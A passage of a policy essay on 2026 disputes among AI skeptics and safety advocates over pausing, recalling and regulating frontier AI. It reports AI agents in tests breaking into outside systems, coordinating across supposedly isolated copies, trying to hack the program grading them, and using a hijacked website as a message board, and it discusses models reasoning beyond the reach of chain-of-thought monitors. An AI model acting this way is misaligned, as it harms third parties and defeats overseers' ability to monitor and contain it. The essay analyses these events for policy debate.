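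The Senate letter leaves out thresholds, fines and the content of the standards, but a senator could still use it to judge a bill. The revised FRONTIER Act, for example, meets the letter's third demand but not its first.

### The missing skeptics

None of the five individuals who signed the Senate letter is a well-known capability skeptic. Marcus, Narayanan, Kapoor, Melanie Mitchell and Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who helped popularize the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", did not sign it, though the organizers may never have asked them. FLI did not name any of these skeptics when it announced the other two texts. It is unclear whether they are among the thousands of others who signed the Statement or the hundreds who signed the Declaration, or what reasons they would give for signing or not signing.

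Their earlier positions suggest some obstacles. In a public debate in 2023, Mitchell argued alongside LeCun that AI did not pose an existential threat, which is hard to reconcile with "plausibly existential". Bender and three co-authors criticized FLI's pause letter that year for feeding AI hype. The Decoder reported a similar split over the Statement on Superintelligence, as some people in the field considered warnings of existential risk exaggerated or even strategic. Marcus prefers to talk of "catastrophic" risk. He might also have disliked the Senate letter's third demand, since he had left room for limited preemption in his article that May.

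Narayanan and Kapoor have a more developed test. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they gave three signs that a government intervention is extraordinary and needs an unusually strong justification:

- it restricts an activity because of harms that people expect, not harms that have happened
- it limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm
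- it bypasses the normal process of making law, for instance through an emergency declaration

A ban on superintelligence clearly has the first feature and probably the second. The Senate letter's demands do much better. Congress would pass the rules in the ordinary way, and the signatories could point to incidents that had already occurred. A company is also more directly responsible when its own agent breaks into someone else's computers during a test than when a customer misuses its product. Narayanan and Kapoor already supported audits, so they would probably object mainly to the mandatory standards, and their objection would depend on whether those standards became a licensing requirement for releasing a model. They also asked people who favor drastic measures to say where they would stop. The signatories called their list a "minimum threshold", which leaves open what else they might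 demand.

Organizations find it easier to sign joint declarations than individual critics do. Consumer Reports can support mandatory audits without a view on when AGI will arrive, and its reputation for product testing doesn't depend on whether it does. Its members can also disagree about extinction risk. Critics like Marcus and Bender are known for their judgments about what AI can and cannot do, so people read their signatures as a sign that their forecasts have changed.

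Marcus signed the pause letter in 2023 because of "a perfect storm of corporate irresponsibility", widespread use, a lack of rules, and unknowns, as he explained in *The Open Letter Controversy*. A sympathetic reader replied that his position had lost its nuance through his association with FLI and others "who ally themselves to AGI narratives".

Forecasters on the other side also have reputations to protect, but signing these texts is less of a risk for them. Kokotajlo could sign both the Statement and the Senate letter because their wording on risk is milder than what he already says in public. Most individual signers of a joint letter are therefore people who share its premises, and counting the skeptics among them will understate how many skeptics would support its demands.

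One way around this is to attach a separate statement, as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute did with one about AI's limits. An individual could do the same. Nate Soares, who has argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, signed FLI's Statement although he would have written a different one. Mowshowitz said that both of them wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences". But someone who thinks the whole idea of superintelligence is hype has more than a small disagreement with the Statement.

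## Rogue AI agents and the calls for a pause in 2026

Marcus did not sign the September 2026 letter to the Senate, but he had already asked for more drastic measures than its signatories did. On September 4 he called for a pause of OpenAI, and five days later he proposed a public boycott of generative AI. In October he wanted the White House to order a recall of AI agents with internet access. A series of break-ins had persuaded him that milder steps were not enough.

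In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests.

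### Faulty product or early loss of control

Marcus at first treated the Hugging Face break-in as a lapse in ordinary computer security, and in *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) he stood by his judgment that good security practice would probably have prevented it. He also quoted OpenAI's report, which described a routine test of how well the models could hack, run without the filters that normally stop them from trying. He wrote that the break-in might well not have happened with the filters on. On this view, the agents were unreliable software to which a careless company had given too much access. He had told the Senate much the same about Auto-GPT in 2023.

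The incident doesn't perfectly fit his older theory that danger depends on how much power people give an AI. At Hugging Face, the agents got into a system that nobody had given them access to, which takes some skill.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw the agents' behavior as an early loss of control. He described them as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they tried to hack the program grading them. He worried about this behavior in more capable agents. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

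METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. That behavior could be explained as a program misunderstanding its job, or as what safety researchers have long predicted, a system pursuing its score at the expense of the task. Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents is just as ambiguous. The company judged that the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but had not tried to hide what they were doing.

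The coordination at Hugging Face is harder to explain by unreliability alone, since random errors would not usually send 700 agents in the same direction. But copies of one model share its flaws, so they could all go wrong in the same way.

The two explanations differ more clearly in their predictions. If the problem was poor security, the incidents should become rarer once companies isolate their tests properly and leave the filters on. If it was an early loss of control, those precautions should work only until the agents become better at escaping than the staff are at containing them. A few months of incidents at companies that were still fixing their procedures is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

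Some critics of AI hype accepted neither explanation. Salvaggio (2026), in *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, called 2026 "The year of rogue AI that wasn't". He accused companies preparing to sell shares of inflating their value with stories about a product powerful enough to destroy all life. He also quoted the writer Kevin Baker's complaint that press reports of an "AI error" in a US attack that killed children at an Iranian school had made the deaths seem like something better software could have prevented. One could make a similar complaint about the phrase "rogue agent", because it draws attention away from the people who ran the test.

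Marcus had made part of Salvaggio's argument in 2024, when he accused the big companies of using talk of doom to make their AI sound smarter. In September 2026 he still accepted that some of the warnings might be marketing, but he thought the risks behind them were real. The break-ins had brought Marcus, but not Salvaggio, closer to safety advocates.

### Pausing OpenAI

Marcus began his September 4 post by recalling how often he had urged calm. He still thought GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, was probably not AGI. He wrote that he was "freaked about" OpenAI, not "imminent AGI."

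Marcus had long considered Altman untrustworthy, and now he had three new complaints. Astra had made it harder for people to monitor a model's reasoning. A former OpenAI employee had published an essay that Marcus took as a request to accept rogue AI as a fact of life. In another incident, OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it as a message board, and OpenAI officials had reportedly known about this for weeks and kept quiet.

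Marcus asked Congress to investigate OpenAI and consider sanctioning or pausing it. His model was receivership, in which an outsider runs a troubled company until it has dealt with its main problems. He would not trust OpenAI until it had replaced Altman and Brockman, its president. He put the chance of a major cyber incident attributable to OpenAI in the next twelve months at well over 50%.

Receivership would suit a company whose main problem is its managers. It would do less about problems with the agents, because a new manager would take over the same models, and Marcus himself says nobody in the industry really knows how to make them reliable.

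### The loss of readable reasoning

Safety researchers made the complaint about monitoring. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other programs read that text for signs that the model is planning something harmful. Ryan Greenblatt, whose post Marcus reproduced, reported that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out any reasoning. Earlier models could do only basic word problems that way.

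Marcus called monitoring "not especially reliable, but better than nothing". He wrote that OpenAI's own data showed some loss of monitorability in Astra, particularly for "destructive actions", and that the company had released the model anyway for a modest gain in performance. He added that the safety community was outraged, "with good reason".

This argument fits Marcus's view of language models less well than any other safety argument he has adopted. Greenblatt was alarmed because Astra had become much better at reasoning silently, but if a model cannot reason, it has no hidden reasoning to worry about. Still, a readable record is useful for finding mistakes as well as scheming, so Marcus can want to keep it without agreeing with Greenblatt about what it will reveal.

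Marcus also blamed the government. Brockman had said that the White House vetted Astra and approved its release, and Marcus inferred that officials weren't looking at monitorability at all. He admitted he did not know what they looked at, and he considered that secrecy a major problem in itself.

### The case for a boycott

A few days later, Marcus gained a new argument from AI researchers' own warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had just left the industry, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10% within ten years and said no plan yet existed for aligning superintelligence.

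In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) used Hubinger's estimate as an admission without accepting it as accurate. He argued that the companies were, by their own account, doing something irreversible and incredibly dangerous without the public's consent. The charge is serious even if the estimate is far too high, because people who believe they are taking such a risk should not take it on everyone else's behalf.

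Marcus himself does not worry much about extinction. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he wrote. He argued that humans are spread across the globe, genetically diverse and resilient, and that if machines tried to take over, people would fight back and some would survive. He worries about catastrophes short of extinction, including pathogens designed with AI, wars started or escalated by AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure.

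Marcus's argument about resilience shows at most that some people would survive. But existential risk also includes a permanent loss of human control, which scattered survivors might not be able to reverse. His dystopia could overlap with what others call doom, depending on how bad and how lasting it is. His examples are mostly disasters from which a society could eventually recover, so some disagreement remains, though less than the labels "dystopia" and "doom" suggest.

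Marcus argued that machines are too unreliable to trust, and that people are rapidly giving them more power anyway. He explicitly said the problem was not that they are "too smart". He wanted a pause in building, "or at least deploying", what he called incorrigible AI. Safety researchers normally use that word for a system that resists correction. Marcus used it for any AI that people cannot trust or align with human values, a much broader category that would include an unreliable system that does not resist correction.

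He looked for a remedy in older, deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. He pointed out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website, which is true, but neither could have done so even if it had malfunctioned. Deterministic software can also be unreliable, since it can make the same mistake every time. His stronger point is that engineers can inspect and test a simple program much more thoroughly than a language model, but the agents' customers pay for work that nobody knows how to write simple programs for.

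Marcus saw no reason for a permanent ban on AI, or even on superintelligence. He still hoped AI could be a force for good and said the pause could end once the companies had fixed their own problems. He differs from people who want to stop superintelligence indefinitely, though FLI's 2025 Statement also allowed its ban to end.

He answered the objection that China would carry on regardless by writing that it was time to make a deal with China. He endorsed another person's proposal on the condition that "existential" be changed to "catastrophic". A week later, the senators received a letter containing the word "existential".

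The boycott was a last resort. Marcus wrote that he had been optimistic when he testified in 2023 but had since lost faith in the government because nothing substantial had come to a vote. A boycott doesn't require Congress to act. It would reduce the companies' income, but it would not directly stop tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### The recall

Marcus made his case on television that autumn. On September 29, technology executives met President Trump, who said the United States could not afford to lose its lead over China. That evening, Marcus argued on PBS News that self-regulation was not enough (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). In an interview on October 5, he warned that AI would lead to deaths and that the White House's reliance on self-policing left infrastructure vulnerable (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless'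 technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

A *New York Times* report about a fairly serious incident at Anthropic then led Marcus to demand that the White House impose a temporary recall of AI agents. He had thought of OpenAI as unusually careless, but the same kind of failure at a second company suggested to him that the technology was at fault. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) wrote on October 10 that companies should withdraw current agents until they could fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". The administration had asked companies for more disclosure, which he compared to asking criminals to file monthly reports on their crimes.

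The comparison with cars works well in some respects. A regulator that recalls a car needs evidence of a defect, but not a theory of how cars will develop. A capability skeptic can therefore support recalling an AI system without conceding anything about superintelligence. An AI company can also switch off a service it hosts faster than a carmaker can fix the brakes on a million cars.

But a carmaker usually knows what working brakes look like, whereas Marcus doubts that anyone can make language models reliable. Nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. A literal market recall also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during a company's own test. His September demand fit that incident better because it covered building such systems and giving them internet access.

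A reader, Matthew Kastor, asked why people kept saying the AI couldn't be trusted instead of blaming the people who used it to hack everything. He joked that he could get rich from stealing if "the computer did it" were a legal defense. His point was that recalling a product should not excuse the people responsible for what it did.

Demanding a recall was a big step for Marcus, who in May had opposed the mandatory government approval of frontier models then under discussion. The positions are compatible, since approval would have applied to every new frontier model and a recall applies to a product that has already gone wrong. But in his autumn demands he hardly mentioned the harm to innovation, which he had asked legislators to weigh in May.

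### What Marcus wrote afterwards

Rogue agents were only one of Marcus's concerns. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) listed deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, the theft of artists' work, and a wave of hacks that some called "Black October". Marcus conceded that the effects on jobs had been smaller than some had expected.

By mid-November, Marcus was writing about money again. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he argued that the investment bubble was bursting and that language models were still unreliable and bad at following instructions. He admitted that the high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, and he did not repeat his call for a recall. He also suggested that AI-written code might have caused a recent Microsoft outage, which Microsoft denied.

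On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the AI for months, and argued that AGI would not have needed the guidance. Marcus also thought that no one had yet learned a general lesson about how to do mathematics from the 250,000-page proof.

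Yudkowsky saw the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a danger sign. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that people had named such a proof in advance as a warning that dangerously advanced AI was close. He expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that might soon produce weapons-grade material.

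Marcus is right that a human expert mattered a great deal to this proof. But AI had already produced other major results with much less help, so the expert's role here is weak evidence about how much AI can do alone. It also doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's worry about whether the method would carry over to AI research. AI companies employ experts, so they can speed up their research with AI that works well under expert guidance, even if it isn't AGI.

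### Pacing without stopping

Employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow down before the autumn debate over the Hugging Face break-in. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

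Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. Agreeing was easier for them because they were asking for the means to slow down, without committing anyone to use it. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, went further in a personal comment. He compared the race toward self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow it down to survive.

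In September Amodei called for a slowdown, citing the Hugging Face incident and a sharp acceleration since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing role in building its successors. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk. A pause in 2023 would still have been useful to someone worried about unreliable products. Marcus had signed the letter calling for one, so he and Amodei disagree about the value of that earlier pause.

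Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

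According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Altman and Musk quickly backed Dario Amodei, Hassabis backed him more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher who considers Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction "extremely incorrect", made clear in his title that he did not expect the slowdown to succeed.

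Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on November 30, while legislation was stalled and Democrats were preparing to take over both houses of Congress. He warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The essay outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement and let the government block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk.

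Amodei still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could be built safely, it would stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

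### Karpf on who should do the pacing

Dave Karpf, a writer on technology and politics whose book *Vaporware, Inc.* is forthcoming, replied to the first essay within days in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that a commercial race made the risks worse and granted that Amodei was sincere, but pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

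Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that those supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. Without that threat, he expected evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

He also asked who would pay them. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there, and matching the salary would probably mean depending on funders with a stake in the company. METR's November report on Anthropic partly supports both men, since METR published its own estimate but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

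In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argued instead that governments should hold AI companies liable when their products hack websites and enforce the rules strictly. The companies would then slow themselves down to avoid being "fined out of existence". This proposal is attractive to skeptics because it needs no forecast about AI. But the damage at Hugging Face was minimal, so a company that only had to pay for it would have little reason to slow down. Karpf's plan therefore depends on fines far larger than the harm done so far, and legislators would have to justify those fines by the harm that might come next.

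Karpf overstated Amodei's trust in the industry. In September, Amodei already wanted governments to make other companies accept evaluators, and by November he was proposing that governments have the power to block models. It is harder to dismiss Karpf's other suspicion, that the rules Amodei favored were mostly ones that Anthropic already followed and its rivals did not.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

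The AI Futures Project supported much of Amodei's proposed law but thought the slowdown was far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei had written in September about the value of an extra year or two, but Lifland's group did not think researchers were that close to knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Lifland argued that the US could not make the risk that small on its own, because its lead over China was much shorter than the time needed.

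The group estimated how much time some of Amodei's measures would gain. A waiting period would stop a company from using a much more capable new model for AI research during the first 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
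| Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period, if it continued | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks. The group estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because other research would continue. These estimates are medians from wide ranges, and those for the legal waiting period generously assume that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even with those assumptions, the estimated delay is a few months, far short of many years.

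Lifland wanted companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing the race. He preferred limiting the computing power companies use for AI research over Amodei's idea of blocking models that pass a capability threshold without better safeguards. He thought the state of the science made disputes over acceptable risk unavoidable, but he still wanted governments to be able to block models.

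### How far the demands overlap

| | Trigger | Measure | Who enforces it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Break-ins by OpenAI's agents, then Anthropic's | Recall of internet-connected agents; pause in building or at least deploying untrustworthy AI | White House, with a public boycott as a last resort | When the systems are reliable and trustworthy |
| AI Futures Project | AI research close to automating itself | Pause in AI research and development, then an international slowdown | Governments, through a deal that includes China | When people know with high confidence how to build superintelligence safely, or earlier if China insists on racing |
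| Amodei | Faster self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in | Evaluators, mandatory tests and waiting periods, but no general pause | Anthropic voluntarily at first, then governments | No end date; development continues throughout |
| Karpf | A commercial race that companies cannot be trusted to restrain | Liability for hacks and strict regulation | Government, with heavy penalties | Never; these would be ordinary laws |

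All four agree that companies should not be the final judges of their own safety. A law with mandatory outside testing and real penalties would partly satisfy each of them, and the SAFE AI Act has parts of both. Marcus and the AI Futures Project also want a deal with China, and Amodei wants at least an attempt at coordination.

Marcus's recall would apply to products on sale, while the AI Futures Project's pause would apply to research inside companies. A company could comply with the recall by withdrawing every agent from sale, but still alarm Lifland by using them all to develop a more powerful successor. It could also stop its research and keep selling today's agents, which would not address Marcus's complaint. Only his broader September demand, to stop building untrustworthy AI, would restrict much of the same work as a research pause.

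The conditions for ending the pauses also differ, and neither is easy to measure. If a company's agents failed to follow instructions in only one of every million tasks, but customers gave them a billion tasks a day, they would still fail a thousand times a day, and Marcus has not said how many failures he would accept. A safety advocate could be satisfied with that rate and still want the pause to continue, because good behavior in ordinary tasks doesn't show what a system would do once it could outwit the people testing it. A more reliable agent would also be more useful for AI research, so the improvement that ended one pause could make the other seem more urgent.

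This conflict might not arise for years. Marcus doubts that language models can become reliable. If he is right, his temporary pause on them would last until a different kind of AI replaced them. That could be longer than Lifland's pause, which might end as soon as talks with China failed. They would disagree most sharply if researchers built the kind of AI Marcus has wanted for years, one that reasons well and does what people tell it. Marcus would see a reason to reopen the market, while Lifland would want to know whether the AI would stay safe as it became superhuman.

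## Arguments against the alliance, from both sides

Some critics of AI hype would refuse an alliance with safety advocates even if it could pass a law. In late April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", with FLI's Max Tegmark among the speakers. Bender and Hanna (2026) played and mocked clips from it in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast. (Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* with Emily Bender, directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute.) Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, thought Sanders had fallen for the fallacy that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. In her view, progressives assumed they should join safety advocates because the advocates were feuding with the technology industry's right wing.

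Bender and Hanna disagree with Sanders more about evidence than policy. *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (Muldowney, 2025), published in their newsletter, supported several proposals in a report from his Senate committee, including a 32-hour work week and a "robot tax". But it criticized the report for relying on an analysis by ChatGPT to forecast that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years, for repeating estimates from Amodei and Musk, and for not including interviews with workers who might lose their jobs.

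Sunstein argued that people can agree on a measure while setting aside their reasons for it. These critics think the reasons themselves cause harm, because a senator who repeats the industry's claims about its products helps sell them.

Maréchal also complained that the panel blamed an imaginary machine instead of the people who build AI, deploy it and profit from it. Nobody talks about nuclear weapons as if the bombs made the decisions. This is a fair criticism of some speeches, but it need not apply to the laws that safety advocates support. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for harmful actions their models take that nobody intended, regardless of who or what one considers the agent.

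### Whether warnings of extinction sell AI

Marcus accused AI companies in 2024 of using warnings of doom as advertising, and the idea became popular again in the autumn of 2026. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) presented the argument to socialist readers. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made a similar case to *Fortune*'s business readers. Bender had told the BBC in May that the companies' warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (UW Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

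In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and leading critic of the AI industry, said that Musk, Altman and Amodei marketed "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She said their aim was to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

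A reporter told PBS in September that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, also calls the companies' warnings regulatory capture. Gebru wants the law to hold AI companies responsible, while Sacks has attacked proposals to regulate them. People who agree that a warning is self-serving can therefore still disagree about what the government should do.

It is also hard to show that the warnings bring in money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted investors and the resulting rush to build AI made more people worry about extinction. Many people who give the warnings have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely, and Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI companies' main line of work.

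The best evidence for the advertising theory comes from the history of the AI safety movement. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a January 2025 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, argues that people who feared superintelligence spread the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful, and so inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories. Landau-Taylor has no sympathy for most AI regulation, but he agrees with the hype critics on this point. The warnings could have worked as advertising to founders and investors even if the people giving them were sincere.

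One test of a company's sincerity is whether its proposals match its fears. In January 2026, Amodei expected "powerful AI" within a year or two but wanted governments to start with transparency laws. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Shakeel Hashim pointed out that California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass such a law. He wrote that such timid proposals made it "all too easy to dismiss his warnings as hype and bluster". In November, Amodei asked for much more, including a government power to block training runs, which makes his warnings harder to dismiss that way.

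Someone who distrusts the companies can also reach the opposite conclusion to Gebru's. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told the left-wing readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

### Whether they distract from present harms

The hype critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, named data centers and "AI war machines" among the things this talk encourages people to ignore. This claim is easier to test than the one about advertising, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested part of it.

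Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines differed in content but not in tone.

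The participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter. If reading about doom distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

| Question about immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines, earlier study | Effect in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
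| Is AI capable of causing them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| How great would the impact be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Only the first of these six effects was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and it goes against the distraction theory. The only result that favors the theory, the drop of 0.42 points, narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The headlines made people about a quarter of a point more inclined, on the five-point scale, to think AI could cause an existential disaster, but people in every group still considered the immediate harms more likely.

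Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich. That seems right for the general public, but the experiment measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, and Bender and Gebru worry mainly about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a Senate committee that holds a hearing on one subject has to postpone another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the study and lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

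The evidence about institutions is patchy. Hanna and Bender complained that one of the Senate's nine AI Insight Forums in 2023 was entirely about existential risk, but that left eight for other subjects. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that month that hypothetical dangers were drawing away money and legislators' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits the critics' theory better, since three of its four roundtables on risk were related to existential danger.

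Groups that work on bias or labor do not seem to have lost funding either, at least at first. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million for two years, compared with $1 million for three years in its previous grant, in 2021. Two grants can't show what the institute would have received without the talk of extinction. Maréchal raised a different problem in 2026, saying that effective altruists were putting large sums into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Groups that work on bias or labor can keep all their funding and still lose influence if their rivals' funding grows much faster.

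The distraction theory is therefore weak as a claim about public opinion and unproven as a claim about governments. Even if it is true, it does not count against every joint campaign. A law that makes companies liable for what their agents do, or protects whistleblowers, addresses both present and future harms. The objection applies more strongly to a panel like Sanders's, which, according to Hanna, mentioned labor and data centers only in asides.

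### Allies who blur the message

Safety advocates have their own reason to be wary of the alliance, because other groups have taken over their terms before. Landau-Taylor described how they first called their subject "AI safety", until people concerned with lesser risks than extinction adopted the name for its prestige. They switched to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", which others were unlikely to adopt, but it never caught on.

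The loss of a specific meaning for "AI safety" matters if it changes what legislators think they are voting for. A politician who promises "AI safety" can keep that promise by passing a rule on chatbots for children, which does nothing about a system that escapes its developer's control. In 2024, Marcus feared the opposite, that legislators would pass a bill about catastrophes and think they had finished regulating AI.

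Some activists now combine many objections to AI in a single appeal. Wynd Kaufmyn, an engineer and professor whom Democracy Now! described as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development, spoke from the San Francisco County Jail in August 2026. She blamed AI for surveillance, fascism, unemployment, suicides and mass shootings, and said the companies' leaders knew they were putting all of humanity at risk. Almost any listener can find a reason in that list to join her, but a politician can't tell from it which harms a bill would have to prevent to satisfy her.

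Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who campaigns against manipulative technology, thinks the cause needs breadth. In an April 2026 podcast with Sam Harris, he discussed job losses, AI companions that manipulate people, and the collapse of shared information, and called for a broad "human movement", according to Shortform's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*. He thought there was little time left to act. On that view, advocates cannot wait for most voters to fear superintelligence, so they should work with the fears voters already have.

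The record since 2024 mostly supports him. Consumer groups that had never worried about extinction signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate, even though it used the word "existential". FLI had to accept a letter that didn't call for a ban on superintelligence, but it did not have to stop calling for one itself. Dilution is a serious risk only for a group that gives up its separate campaign or has the money and staff for only one.

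### What opponents of regulation made of GPT-5

Capability skeptics can also help the other side without meaning to. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after a long build-up, and many people, including Marcus, found it disappointing. In January, Altman had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August, he was saying that the term wasn't useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*).

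Two days after the release, Sacks announced on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced his reasoning. He wrote that the best models were performing about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own specialties, whereas the doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He also wrote that fears of mass unemployment were as overhyped as AGI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

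Krishnan's complaint about distraction sounds much like Bender's, but Bender wants regulators to focus on other harms, while Krishnan was working for an administration that wanted fewer rules on AI.

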